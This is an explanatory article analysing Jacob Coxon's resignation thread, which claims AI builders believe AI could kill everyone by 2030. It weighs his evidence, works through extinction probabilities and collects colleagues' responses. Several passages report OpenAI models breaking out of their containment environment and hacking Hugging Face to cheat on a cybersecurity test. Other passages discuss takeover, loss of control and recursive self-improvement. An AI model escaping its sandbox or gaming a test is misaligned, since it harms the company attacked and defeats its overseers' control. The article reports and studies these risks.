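# Jacob Coxon's resignation statement and its claim that AI's builders believe AI could kill everyone by 2030

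## What did Jacob Coxon say when he left Anthropic?

Jacob Coxon is a British AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he resigned from Anthropic and published seven posts on the social network X explaining why. In the third, he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ..." The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

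Coxon's claim is primarily a report of what AI's builders believe. He could be a good witness to their beliefs without being any authority on whether they are right.

Coxon posted his statement as a thread of posts on X in September, though people sometimes call it a letter or date it to October. It is separate from an open letter circulating at the time, whose signatories wanted to slow AI development down. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had signed that letter and linked to it when he recommended Coxon's thread. On the day he left, Coxon also wrote a message to colleagues saying that he feared human extinction without global coordination, according to ChinaTechNews's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile.

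### The seven posts

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Both products run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. People who had quit OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report. When Coxon left, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to stay ahead of each other and of Chinese developers.

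In the first post, Coxon announced his resignation and gave his background. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement. To make a better model, researchers have to think up a change, write the code, run the experiments and train the result. If a model became good enough to do all of that, it could produce a better model, which would do the next round of research faster, and so on. The people who started this loop could lose control of it. Progress could also stall if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

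Definitions of AI self-improvement vary in how futuristic they sound. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a hypothetical future AI that automatically improves its own capabilities. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview with Coxon reprinted by The Bhutanese, uses a less futuristic definition, in which companies rely on their powerful internal models to speed up the development of the next ones. Companies can do a lot of this even if no one has built an AI that improves itself automatically. Coxon told Booth that, at minimum, he wants the leading companies to agree not to accelerate the process, which suggests he thinks it has already begun.

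The second post is about power. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," Coxon wrote, and he predicted that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources." Everyone had watched the progress in each of these domains, he added, and it was not slowing. (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (2026) reproduces this post and the next one word for word.)

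Coxon could point to recent events for the first two items. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of the computing environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. Coxon thinks mathematics best shows the speed-up that could revolutionize a field overnight. Booth's example is OpenAI's announcement that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with roughly 10,000 AI agents working at once for 88 hours. The third item, acquiring real power and resources, matters most for extinction. Escaping containment is some evidence for it, but breaking into a company to cheat on a test is far less than holding power in the world. Coxon's sentence presents the three together as if the evidence for each were equally good.

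Coxon then claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. He immediately added, "This is not a marketing stunt," because sceptics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. He said many executives and senior researchers instead play down the danger in public. They "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible," he wrote, but he hears the same people "express fear privately." He ended the post by saying that no other human activity is this dangerous.

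Coxon named nobody, which makes his third post hard to test. If executives tone down what they tell reporters, a calm interview is only weak evidence against him, though it isn't evidence for him either. It would help if people inside the companies said the same thing under their own names, and some did within a day.

In the fourth post, Coxon compared his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." This is in slight tension with his claim in the previous post about what "the people building AI" earnestly believe, since people who have not taken in the stakes can hardly hold an earnest belief about them. The phrase therefore can't refer to everyone building AI.

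Coxon thought Anthropic has the opposite problem. Its people understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first," because they think no other company will behave responsibly, and so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk." The reasoning is roughly that somebody is going to build superintelligence, and it would be better if the builder were careful. Anthropic is careful, or more careful than the rest, so it should get there first, which means moving fast. But a rival who distrusts Anthropic can make the same argument for itself, and then everyone speeds up, including people who would all prefer to go slowly. paddo describes Coxon's reasoning as Anthropic's founding argument, stated by someone who is leaving because of it.

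The fifth post is about who gets to decide, and it depends on the idea of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. This is hard because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software, but train the model and then find out how it behaves. Marks says the available methods can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but can't align them robustly. He says the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

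So a company that enters the race is betting that it can get alignment done at racing speed. Coxon wanted a very high bar for that bet. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as demanding "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available." Accepting the race and entering the "endgame" was a "hubristic gamble," he wrote, one that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack." (Slack is the chat program that many offices use.)

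Coxon makes two complaints. The first is that the companies can't be confident enough that racing is the best option left. The second is that the decision isn't theirs to make. The second would apply even if Anthropic were right about everything, because a company that correctly judges itself the safest developer still has no right to risk the lives of people it never asked.

Coxon was more hopeful in the sixth post. He argued that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made "pacing agreements" (agreements about how fast to develop AI) between American AI companies more viable. But he did not think the United States was on track to prevent a global race. He wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities."

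Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone is supposed to do about all this. That's a bit harsh, since his sixth post gave a short answer: a "temporary" ban on improving AI capabilities. A ban on *improving* capabilities is narrower than a ban on AI, since, as worded, it would let people go on using the models they already have. But Coxon left out nearly everything that would make such a ban work: who would impose it, how anyone would check compliance, how long "temporary" would last, and what would happen if China declined to join.

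He addressed the last post to researchers still at the companies and urged them to think about the consequences of the environment they work in. He had talked with many colleagues before leaving, and he told Booth he thought researchers stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation," in which people accept that the race is happening, put their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

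Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly" therefore accuses them of taking part in the race at all. The thread contains no leaked memo or covered-up accident, and Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower. He says he only repeated in public what researchers already tell each other in private.

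### Who Coxon is and what he could know

Coxon was 27 when he resigned. He won a silver medal for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and a bronze in 2017, then studied mathematics at Cambridge. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us*, he came across the idea of dangerous AI at school, in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 as he was graduating, was his "wow" moment. He worked for some time as a commodity trader, applying statistical models to energy prices, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field.

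At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. Developers feed the model a huge amount of text, images and code. In the basic version, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. A training program compares each prediction with what came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, because these all help it predict text. Later stages of training shape how it behaves. Will DePue, a former colleague, said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else trains the brain how to behave.

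Coxon worked on making models more capable, whereas most of the prominent researchers who have left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety.

None of this alarmed him much in 2023. He noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave, but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow things down if necessary. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. The Hugging Face attack came two months later, and in late August a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showed that the attack was worse than people had first understood. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses and briefly considered switching to safety work, but decided that even this would feel like "being complicit in the race." He told Booth that he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control, rather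 than because of any single breakthrough.

People also disputed how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to the thread that he was surprised Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job" (reproduced in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). TechSpot dates his move from OpenAI to July 2026, which would make it about two months. Coxon himself told Axios that it was four months. His figure is the best one to use because it fits both the May date and his statement that he left two months short of the six that Anthropic's staff must stay before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the extinction scenario but complains of "lies" about the length of Coxon's time at Anthropic, and suspects that they came from an inaccurate AI-generated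 profile.

Coxon left with no Anthropic shares, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. His first post mentions "three years" at both companies, which is correct as a total, but he spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI.

Coxon's work on pretraining let him see up close how quickly models were improving. On whether anyone can align a superintelligence in time, he is an informed outsider who worked at the same company as people studying the problem. Marcus makes a similar distinction. He says Coxon can presumably testify to thinking that is common, if not universal, at the two companies, but that other parts of his statement are speculative or outside his expertise.

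Even as testimony, the thread has weaknesses. Coxon says that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was guarded, partly because it leaked so much that candid discussion was difficult, and its executives' true views were harder to make out. Of his three years at the two companies, he spent most at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. His line about executives who "express fear privately" therefore presumably relies on those four months more than a reader of the first post would guess.

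Coxon's friends also made him likely to hear more private fear about AI than someone without such friends would. After Cambridge he joined London's rationalist community, which prizes rigorous logical reasoning, and lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and event venue that attracted several future AI insiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now runs a group that forecasts the course of AI, urged him towards resigning on a walk around the Berkeley campus. But DePue remembers him as a "normal researcher" who saw the risks much as most of his peers did and was never their loudest critic. Coxon reports that when he sounded out colleagues before he quit, they broadly agreed that the industry's course carried "significant risks", a much milder claim than the one he later posted.

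## What exactly does the claim mean?

Coxon didn't say how many of AI's builders he meant, how likely they think extinction is, or which year he counts as the end of the decade. Two people could therefore accept his claim and still disagree about whether the danger is tiny or the most urgent problem in the world.

"The people building AI" could mean everyone at the frontier AI companies (the ones that train the most capable models), most of them, or just the senior people who make the decisions. It can't mean everyone, given what Coxon wrote about OpenAI. He was blunter with Booth, saying that far more of OpenAI's staff than Anthropic's had come only for the money or "just haven't really thought about the stakes."

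It is unclear whether Coxon means most of AI's builders. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says many employees at these companies genuinely hold views like Coxon's, but he isn't sure they are a majority. Lambert has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people fear extinction, since he thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. News outlets described the number differently, and "many" is the safest of their wordings: the Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) used "some" people working on AI, AfroTech used "many of the people developing AI," and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used "the teams."

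"Could" is even vaguer. At one extreme, it covers any chance above zero. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, told Fortune (2026) in August that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly described the September warnings as researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance." But someone who puts the odds at one in a billion also thinks they are non-zero, so on this reading the claim means almost nothing.

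At the other extreme, "could" means a chance big enough to act on. Even a small chance can qualify, because a 1% chance of killing all eight billion or so people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. "Could" doesn't mean "will" on either reading. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen.

The claim's deadline depends on when the decade ends. Most people think of the 2020s as ending in December 2029, and Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* uses that reading ("before 2030"). Someone who counts decades from 2021 gets December 2030. These dates were 3.3 and 4.3 years away when Coxon posted.

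It is also unclear what the date applies to. "She could run a marathon by spring" normally means that she'll be able to run one by then, not that she might already have run one. Coxon may similarly have meant that by the end of the decade AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the killing, if it happened, might come later. Headline writers mostly took him to mean that the deaths could happen by that date.

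### A weak reading and a strong one

The weak reading is that some of the people building AI, including senior ones, think there is a chance above zero that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030. A few named people who think this would be enough to establish the claim, and it would be quite surprising if the claim were false.

On the strong reading, most researchers and leaders at the frontier companies think there is at least a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2029. The 1% threshold is a judgement about what level of risk is worth acting on, and someone else might choose 0.1% or 5%.

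The strong reading needs much better evidence. The best would be an anonymous survey asking staff at several companies for the probability of extinction by a stated date. Public statements are a poor substitute. The people who volunteer them are probably more worried than their colleagues, which would make staff seem more afraid than they are. If Coxon is right that executives tone down what they tell the press, that has the opposite effect, and it's hard to know which effect is bigger. Most of the published numbers are also for a different period or a different disaster, so they need converting before they can be used as evidence about 2029.

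### What Coxon said afterwards

Coxon's interviews in the three days after he resigned help clarify the word "could." On CNN, in an extract that Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher* transcribes, he mentioned people's surprise at a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Coxon said people assumed that a man working on the technology couldn't really believe in "this level of danger," but the belief was "completely genuine." Two days later he gave his own estimate. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), he sees a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check.

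Coxon meant a chance of about one in ten, not just a chance above zero, and that is well into the range that people should act on. But that figure covers the period to September 2036, not to 2029 or 2030. It also assumes that the companies don't get things in check. If Coxon thinks they might, his overall estimate should be somewhat below 10%.

He also gave earlier dates, but for different events. i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns* quotes him telling CNN that there is a "very real possibility" of recursive self-improvement "next year, or the year after." After that, he said, the world would enter the phase Hubinger had described, in which there is a chance that everyone could die. Crowdfund Insider reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond human control by the end of next year. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he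 told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity."

Coxon thinks the dangerous period may begin in 2027 or 2028, but none of the dates above is a date by which people die. This fits the marathon reading of his sentence rather well, though he may have written the post on the day he quit without checking which time horizon he was using.

Coxon consistently said that today's models aren't the problem. He told CNN that they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction, and that he worries about the rate of progress. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he describes AI as safe to use now and a possible threat to humanity "one day," without giving a deadline.

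When interviewers pressed him on whether this was too alarmist, Coxon cited the public record. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" and that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction." He pointed Booth to the public statements of the companies' chief executives. The best known is a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, that calls on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority. The statement is good evidence that its signatories thought extinction possible, but it gives no probability or date, so it supports the weak reading without its deadline and gives very little support to the strong one.

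### How headlines changed the claim

The most common change to the claim was to leave out the people who believe it. Fortune's headline for Forlini's article presented the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 as Coxon's own. He does share the fear, so the headline doesn't slander him, but it turned a report of what AI's builders believe into one man's forecast, which a reader would check in a completely different way.

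Other writers combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number. The worst case is the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. Coxon's thread doesn't mention 10%, and Hubinger's 10% was for ten years, as Chen correctly reports in the body of the article. The next day Coxon did give TMZ a figure of 10%, but also for ten years, so it matches the headline's number but not its date.

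*Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) makes the opposite mistake. Its headline presents "within a decade" as Coxon's words, but the article correctly quotes him as writing "by the end of the decade." "Within a decade" means by 2036, about three times as far away as the end of 2029. The later date makes the claim easier to believe, not harder as in Chen's version.

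Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade." Of the three, only Coxon had used that timeframe. Hubinger had written about the next ten years and Samuel Marks about the next few. i24NEWS put "The scenario in which we all die is coming soon" in quotation marks, but the passage it quotes says that a phase with some chance of everyone dying is "coming soon." TMZ said it would reveal "when" robots could wipe out the human race, but it gave a probability over ten years.

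Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* correctly attributed the number to Hubinger and included its timeframe, "within next decade".

### Turning a ten-year risk into a four-year one

It matters quite a lot whether the 10% is for 2030 or 2036. Simple arithmetic can show how much if we assume that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%, that the period starts in September 2026, and that the danger is the same every year.

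Humanity then has a 0.9 chance of surviving the ten years. If every year is equally dangerous, its chance of surviving any single year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. That is a risk of slightly over 1% a year. The chance of surviving t years is 0.9 raised to the power t/10, and the risk is whatever remains:

risk by time t = 1 − 0.9^(t/10)

The risk is about 3.4% by the end of 2029 (t ≈ 3.3) and about 4.4% by the end of 2030 (t ≈ 4.3). Hubinger said *above* 10%, so if the risk is spread evenly, his own figures would be higher.

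Chen's headline kept the number in the estimate but more than doubled the risk it implied. Run backwards, the formula converts a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, at a steady yearly rate, into a ten-year risk of about 22%. If the deadline is the end of 2029, the ten-year risk is about 27%.

Estimates that cover longer periods shrink more when converted to the end of 2029. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, as Fortune reported in its piece on Ibrahim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the same range without a time period. Spread evenly over thirty years from September 2026, Hinton's range comes to between 1.2% and 2.4% by the end of 2029, which is still above the 1% line, but not by much.

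The danger almost certainly varies from year to year, though. The people in this argument think it depends on whether someone builds superintelligence, unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, which is small and the same every year.

If recursive self-improvement starts in 2027 or 2028, as Coxon thinks it may, and quickly produces superintelligence, most of the risk might come early. The danger would be low until then, high for a year or two, and much lower afterwards if people survived with the systems under control. Someone who expects this could place 8 of the 10 percentage points before the end of 2030.

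Alternatively, most of the risk might fall late in the ten years. Self-improvement might run into delays, so that superintelligence arrives in 2033, or superintelligence might arrive in 2029 but take several years to acquire the factories, weapons or influence it would need to kill everyone. In either case, the same person might put the risk by the end of 2030 at 1% or lower. A ten-year estimate of 10% is therefore compatible with anything from roughly zero to 10% by 2030. Spreading the risk evenly gives a sensible middle figure, but finding out what a particular person thinks about 2030 requires asking them.

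### From superintelligence to extinction

Another way to get at the number is to break the disaster into steps. In the scenario that worries Coxon most, three things have to happen before the deadline: someone builds superintelligence, humans lose control of it, and everyone dies. The chance of all three is

P(superintelligence in time) × P(loss of control, given that) × P(everyone dead in time, given both)

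Suppose, using invented numbers, that there's a 50% chance of superintelligence arriving by 2030, a 20% chance that people lose control of it if it arrives, and a 50% chance that everyone is dead by 2030 if they lose control. Then the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

Each number should be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. A person might be confident that researchers will know how to control superintelligence by 2045 but much less confident that they could control one that a company rushes out in 2028. The 2028 figure belongs in a chain that ends in 2029 or 2030.

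A tight deadline lowers the probability in two ways, because superintelligence has to arrive by 2030 and also has to kill everyone by then. If the chance that it arrives in time drops from 50% to 10% and the other estimates stay the same, the risk falls from 5% to 1%. People who agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence would be can therefore differ by a factor of five on the risk by 2030 because they disagree about when it will arrive.

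The chain also leaves out the possibility that people use AI well short of superintelligence to design a biological weapon, one of the paths to catastrophe that Axios lists in its piece on the extinction debate. A full estimate would add the chance of extinction by that route.

The first two steps alone give the chance of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control that humans can't take back, whether or not anyone dies. With the invented numbers, that chance is 10%, twice the chance of extinction. So the same person could honestly answer "10%" or "5%", depending on whether the question was about takeover or extinction.

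The outcome is often unclear when people give their p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparably terrible. Lambert complains that people who talk about existential risk mean very different things by it, and credits Hubinger for at least writing "kill all humans." Marks wrote of extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)," which might include machines permanently ruling over surviving humans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Fortune told its readers that this referred to "our existence," which he may have meant but didn't say.

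Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, separates the steps more carefully than most. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humans to "permanently lose control of it," and that in that case "most people could die." He expects the takeover on that condition, but says only that deaths could follow, and he refers to most people rather than everyone. His older estimate of 10% to 20%, which Fortune (2023) reported, was also for a takeover that left many or most humans dead. If AI killed nine people in ten, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, but 800 million people would survive, so the claim that AI would "kill us all" would still be false.

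Coxon himself moves between these outcomes. When Booth asked about AI models escaping human control, he called it "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act. "Default" suggests he thinks it more likely than not. Yet he puts the chance of extinction at 10% over ten years, also assuming the companies don't change course. If both estimates are right and he meant a real takeover, he must think fewer than one in five such takeovers would kill everyone within the decade. More likely, he was also including smaller escapes, like the one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

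## Did people still working at the AI companies agree with him?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support 83 minutes after Coxon posted his claim, and at least four other Anthropic employees backed Coxon over the next two days. Their posts were more about the danger than the 2030 date. Hubinger's probability estimate was the only one that news outlets picked up.

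### Replies from Anthropic

Hubinger replied to Coxon's post, "Jacob is correct here," and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The reply had 40.2 million views and Coxon's post had 24.1 million when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected them two days later.

Hubinger wrote "we" when describing the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. His post is therefore evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but not that his colleagues share his estimate.

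It's less clear whether he endorsed Coxon's date. He was quoting the post that contains it, so "correct here" might cover the date too. But he restated the belief without the date, and his own estimate covered a longer period. Someone who sees a 10% chance over ten years presumably thinks some of that risk comes before 2030, which is enough to agree that AI "could" kill everyone by then. The safest reading is that he agreed about the danger but didn't commit to the date.

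Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is "low," as GDN Online reports, and he didn't explain how a future system would wipe people out. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. His 10% is a guess about systems nobody has built, so nobody can check it by examining the current version of Claude.

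Hubinger had stronger grounds for writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to get one. His job puts him in a position to know, and the admission is embarrassing for his employer. Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, similarly said that there is no "viable scientific plan" yet for the risks from self-improving AI. Samuel Marks described a plan in which AIs align their successors, but he introduced it with "insofar as there is a plan."

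Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), posted in a personal capacity. He came closest to Coxon's date. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and added in a separate sentence, "This could happen in the next few years." A few years from September 2026 would be about 2029 or 2030. He gave no probability. The Washington Times ran his two sentences together, which makes it appear that the developers believe in the timing too. They may, but the second sentence could equally be Marks's own opinion.

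Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he's right, this matters more than one more frightened researcher would, because senior staff decide what the companies build. It also fits Coxon's account of executives who sound calmer in the press than they do in private. But Marks offered no figures, and he presumably knows his own company much better than the others. (TechSpot credits this remark to Coxon, which turns two witnesses into one.)

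Marks said these people carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. Coxon's post about the race had mentioned only the second reason.

Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*). He could say that and still disagree with almost any detail, including the 2030 date.

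Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that "this is a common sentiment amongst my peers." She was quoting Coxon's first post, in which he accused the companies of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His claim that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade comes two posts later. Wang's peers may well fear extinction too, but she didn't quite say so.

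Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance that "we make it out of this situation alive." He expected a great many colleagues across the industry to feel the same. A chance of survival above 99% can't rise by another 1%, so if Thomas meant this literally, he puts the risk at roughly 1% or more. He sounds as though he puts it much higher, but he gave no deadline.

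### Replies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's staff were more guarded. Jason Wolfe, a member of its technical staff, wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction." But he thought AI could go badly in a number of ways, and that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid them all. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that she also thought the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Both views are compatible with expecting humanity to survive.

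Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his own warning in a blog post on 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread, so he wasn't replying to Coxon. He wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon complained in nearly the same words that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," though Pachocki seems to have done so.

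Pachocki expected the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development, and he called for extreme caution. Nolan reports that Pachocki favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules that would hold every company to a more measured pace. Pachocki also argued that researchers need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, which is a reason to keep developing it. The passages reporters quoted contain no forecast of extinction or estimate of its odds.

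Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after the thread, wrote that rapid acceleration could bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His timing is close to Coxon's, but it refers to losing control, not to anyone dying. Christiano is also a board member, not an employee.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who had left Google DeepMind in June, gave the fullest endorsement of anyone with a background there. "Jacob is right," he wrote: "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet." He said his day job had been to think about how to stop that. Like Hubinger, Turner quoted the post that included the date but didn't repeat the date himself.

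Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default outcome. He gave his view before the thread, in an interview that PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind AGI safety head doubts catastrophic AI risk by default* summarises. An AI would need to pursue ambitious goals over a long period to take over the world, and Shah doubts this will happen by default because he thinks current systems are more likely to chase short-term rewards than to develop such goals. Coxon had told Booth that models escaping human control was "the default trajectory."

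Shah disagrees about how likely the disaster is. He accepts that it could happen, so his view fits the weak reading of Coxon's claim but perhaps not the strong one. His job is similar to Hubinger's, so working on alignment full time evidently doesn't make everyone as alarmed as Hubinger is.

The people who rejected the warning outright mostly worked elsewhere. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop" that was easy to get caught up in. The silence of everyone else at the companies is hard to interpret. An employee who thinks talk of extinction is silly could have pleased investors by saying so, but might also have been attacked on X.

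### What the companies said

Anthropic's official response was bland. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "always been transparent that AI will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks," and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

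The phrase "unprecedented risks" could mean mass unemployment or the death of everyone on Earth. Anthropic declined to comment on its employees' posts, according to GDN Online, so it neither confirmed nor denied Hubinger's account of what "we" believe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports. OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the resignation.

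### The July letter

On 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that Marks linked to. The letter was milder than Coxon's statement. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and roughly 1,400 by the time of Coxon's thread.

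The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, because its competitors would pull ahead. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world choose how fast automated AI development goes.

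The signatories wanted governments and companies to have a way to slow down in case they needed one, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The letter doesn't list the tools for this, but some signatories had ideas. Wolfe wanted American developers to disclose more about how they train their most advanced models and use them internally, followed by ways for countries to verify that others are keeping to an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted that antitrust law would be a problem because it restricts what competitors may agree to do.

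The statement doesn't use the word "extinction" or give any date. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, was less impressed. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while the signatories would mean machines that could replicate, improve themselves and replace humanity. Fortune (2026) also found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the drafters had regulators in mind, since the government had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

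The signatories' personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion," the point at which AI's ability to create better AI grows at a runaway pace, and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. But another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, did not favour stopping and saw "a thousand beautiful futures" ahead. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Shah signed too. Signing therefore doesn't show that someone agreed with Coxon's claim.

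Still, senior leaders at the companies signed the letter, including Amodei; Pachocki; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who is responsible for AI safety and alignment at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed it. These leaders run much of the research they asked for help in slowing, and they said publicly that it might get beyond anyone's control.

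Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, counted signatures on the first evening and divided them by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

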